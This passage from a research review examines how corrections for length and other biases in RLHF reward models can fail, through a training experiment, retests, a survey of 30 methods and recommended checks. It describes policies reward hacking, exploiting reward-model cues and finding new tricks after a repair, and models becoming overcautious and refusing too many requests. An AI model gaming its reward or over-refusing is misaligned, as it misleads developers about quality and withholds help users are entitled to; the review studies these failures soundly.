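The theorem makes sense because the outcome of training depends on the starting policy, and a fixed set of other models' answers contains no information about that policy. It shows that a correction can fail despite a good benchmark score, and that adding more answers or cues to the benchmark won't change this. It doesn't establish how often corrections fail.

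If the test answers come from the starting policy, a developer who knows the strength of the drift penalty can estimate the result of training without running it, by giving more weight to the answers that training would make more common. This works poorly if training favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them.

Benchmarks that only count correct choices also don't measure the size of score differences. If a correction halves every difference in score, the reward model still ranks the answers in the same order, so its accuracy doesn't change. But each improvement now raises the policy's reward by half as much, so training has the same effect as if the developer had doubled the penalty for drifting.

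Under a second theorem, it would be enough to measure real quality and all the other cues in the answers of both trained policies. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is harder to apply, because the developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of cues, and searches like Wang and colleagues' keep finding new cues. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a real test can only rule out substitution among the cues it measures.

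### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

For the training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the policy and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward model. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The score included a penalty:

score = reward model's score − penalty × (tokens / 100)

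The penalty was 0, 4 or 8. At 8, a 200-token answer lost 16 points. The researchers trained four policies at each level for 600 steps, each with a different random seed. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, where a model answers trivia questions in its own words, and MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

| Measure | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
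| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

TriviaQA accuracy fell after training with the penalty but did not change after training without it, so the penalty caused the loss. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer, did not change significantly.

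Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution of confidence for length. They attribute it to reward models' tendency to penalize hedging, which a length penalty discourages further because hedges add words. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The paper doesn't show that training toward greater confidence caused the drop in accuracy.

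The confidence figures are also probabilities the model stated when asked about trivia. Nobody measured whether its ordinary answers sounded surer, or whether the reward model would have scored surer answers higher. The researchers didn't count refusals, although they think refusals are unlikely to explain the loss. It is unclear why a penalty on long answers would hurt performance on trivia questions, which need only a few words.

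The only clear damage came from the heavier penalty, which looks a lot like an overcorrection. It shortened answers to 170 tokens, well below the 192 they had before any training. The lighter penalty brought them to 188, close to their original length, and its drop in accuracy from 0.56 to 0.52 could be chance.

Even the size of the large drop is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52 with the heavier penalty and 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. The intervals don't overlap, but the true drop could be anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 20.

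An earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite in support, used the same kind of penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Quality still declined late in training, but those models became overcautious and refused too many requests. A length penalty can therefore fail in more than one way, and a developer who tracked only confidence would have missed the excess refusals.

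### Two published corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two existing corrections for length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a smooth curve to the scores of many answers of different lengths, then subtracts from each score the curve's value at that answer's length. Fein and colleagues find the pattern of activity inside the reward model that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt, and remove it.

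A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, with and without a correction. On AlpacaEval prompts, the curve correction worked very well by the usual measure: the average absolute correlation between length and score across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and the average correlation within a prompt rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The overall and within-prompt correlations can differ because prompts differ. Requests for essays might get long answers with high scores, while requests for a name get short answers with low scores. Length and score would then be correlated overall even if the reward model ignored length when comparing two essays. Subtracting the overall trend would make the reward model penalize the longer essay.

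The next table shows the correlation within prompts and the length-adjusted win rate of answers picked by the corrected reward model against those picked by the original. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, curve | Correlation, activity pattern | Win rate, curve | Win rate, activity pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
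| Allen AI 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

With the curve, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the curve instead made all five models favor longer answers. This may be because harder problems probably get longer solutions and lower scores, so removing that trend would reward length. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 percentage points for the Allen AI model and by less than 1 point for two others, while the remaining two stayed level or improved slightly.

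The results support the claim that a correction can pass a test on pooled answers and still produce errors in the comparisons that selection relies on. They are not evidence of substitution, because length was the only cue the researchers measured. Most of the differences in win rate are also small.

The comparison between the two methods also needs some caution. Three of the paper's five authors helped develop the activity-pattern method, which did better and was built from comparisons within prompts. The researchers used one standard setting for the curve instead of tuning it for each reward model. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues trained policies directly on the corrected scores and reported length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with uncorrected scores.

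### How well benchmarks predict training results

Reward-model benchmarks have some value for predicting policy performance. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of noise and then optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's RewardBench accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Higher scores usually meant better policies, but reward models with similar scores could produce quite different ones.

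Ivison and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. The policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other and came from single runs, so the order could easily be luck. The comparison still suggests that a lead of several points on a benchmark may make little difference after training.

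The correlation between reward scores and the corrected cue can also change once the policy writes the answers. Ryan Park and colleagues calculated the scores implied by policies trained with direct preference optimization. These scores had little correlation with length on the original preference data but a substantial one on the policies' own answers. Adding a length penalty made the answers shorter, yet length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in scores in 11 of 12 settings.

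### Thirty papers and the missing measurements

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases. None had reported enough to establish success by their standard:

- five had made policies worse in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retest above
- 12 had improved a policy, but without measuring enough other cues to rule out substitution
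- 13 had not measured, or had not isolated, the effect of the correction on a policy's quality

No paper had measured the trained policy's confidence.

A method without this evidence hasn't necessarily failed. The researchers applied a standard that didn't exist when most of these papers came out, and winning more comparisons is evidence that a policy has improved. The standard also makes side effects easier to miss in small studies, because the researchers treat a change in another cue as zero if it is within the margin of error, and small studies have wider margins.

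The methods closest to counterfactual pairs all fall in the group of 12. RRM, which pairs answers with prompts they weren't written for, raised a policy's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. The paper tracked only one of the cues it aimed to correct, length. It also reported that the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Kim and colleagues reported only one cue in their policy's answers, which was length. Their test of length bias used only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so an overcorrected reward model that always chose the shorter answer would have passed.

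Crome reports the most measurements, including answer length and how often the policy refused harmless requests under best-of-N selection. With Crome's reward model, refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than with the uncorrected one, regardless of the number of answers sampled. This difference may be too small to matter, and the paper gives no margin of error. But one might expect this side effect from a method whose largest benchmark gain was on safety.

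The survey also includes a method that trains the reward model to give similar scores whatever the value of an unwanted feature, without constructing pairs. Its main version reduced bias and improved accuracy on two collections of reviews. Another version lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, though the training run may have failed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair is not in the survey, and they tested it only on fixed sets of answers.

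### Would counterfactual pairs have the same effect?

The training experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. It also penalized every token equally, whether the token was padding or part of a needed explanation. Training on counterfactual pairs can instead make a reward model penalize padding and still reward useful detail.

How much this helps depends on the training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs teach a general penalty much like the one in the experiment, and Crome's ties and improved answers do this less. A rewriter that removes padding might also delete "I'm not certain, but", and a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalize hedging as well as length. Researchers can check for this by counting the hedges in both versions of each answer.

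*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested a method closer to this kind of repair. The researchers trained a policy, identified the tricks it had used to raise its score, and built new pairs from its answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer in each pair used none of the tricks and scored high on the original reward model, while the rejected answer used at least one. They then retrained the reward model on these pairs and trained a policy against it.

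The policy's scores on MindEval, a separate test, rose and then fell, while the scores the reward model gave it kept rising. The same thing had happened before the repair, but with mostly different tricks. This is the best evidence so far that correcting known biases can leave a policy able to exploit others. The old reward model might also have rewarded the new tricks, so the result doesn't show that the repair created or strengthened them. The two answers in each pair could also differ in many ways besides the trick, so the pairs weren't counterfactual.

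*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested RRM and two other reward models designed to resist exploitation, in a setting where biased answers were also of higher quality. The share of biased answers rose during training with all three, reaching nearly 100% with one of the others but no more than 67% with RRM. The policy trained with RRM also improved more slowly. When bias and quality are correlated, a reward model that resists the bias may also lose some of the quality.

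A reward can also stay accurate throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model to judge answers to questions with known solutions, and the reward was the judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in each run. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, and longer answers earned no extra reward. The runs were short, and the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters. This kind of checking needs an answer key.

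### Checks during training

Lamparth and colleagues recommend four checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias from a reward model:

- use the corrected model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measure the quality of the resulting answers
- measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, including the cues that the correction didn't target
- report how spread out the scores are before and after the correction, since a change in scale affects training
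- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families

They also advise measuring quality independently of the reward. An LLM judge that shares the reward model's preferences would approve of the same tricks.

Liu and colleagues come fairly close to testing this with BiasReducer. They used the original and corrected versions of a reward model for both best-of-N selection and training, with one Qwen policy and one Llama policy. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged quality, unnecessary length and sycophancy separately. The main omission is that it did not judge confidence.

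No one has run all of these checks on a reward model repaired with counterfactual pairs. A direct test would compare three reward models: the original, one given extra training on ordinary pairs, and one given the same amount of training on counterfactual pairs. Two starting policies with four seeds each would require 24 training runs, twice as many as in the length-penalty experiment. More seeds would be better, because four seeds there left a standard error of about 6 points on trivia accuracy at the heavier penalty. Raters could then compare the policies' answers and mark the errors they find, while the researchers check the same answers against known facts.
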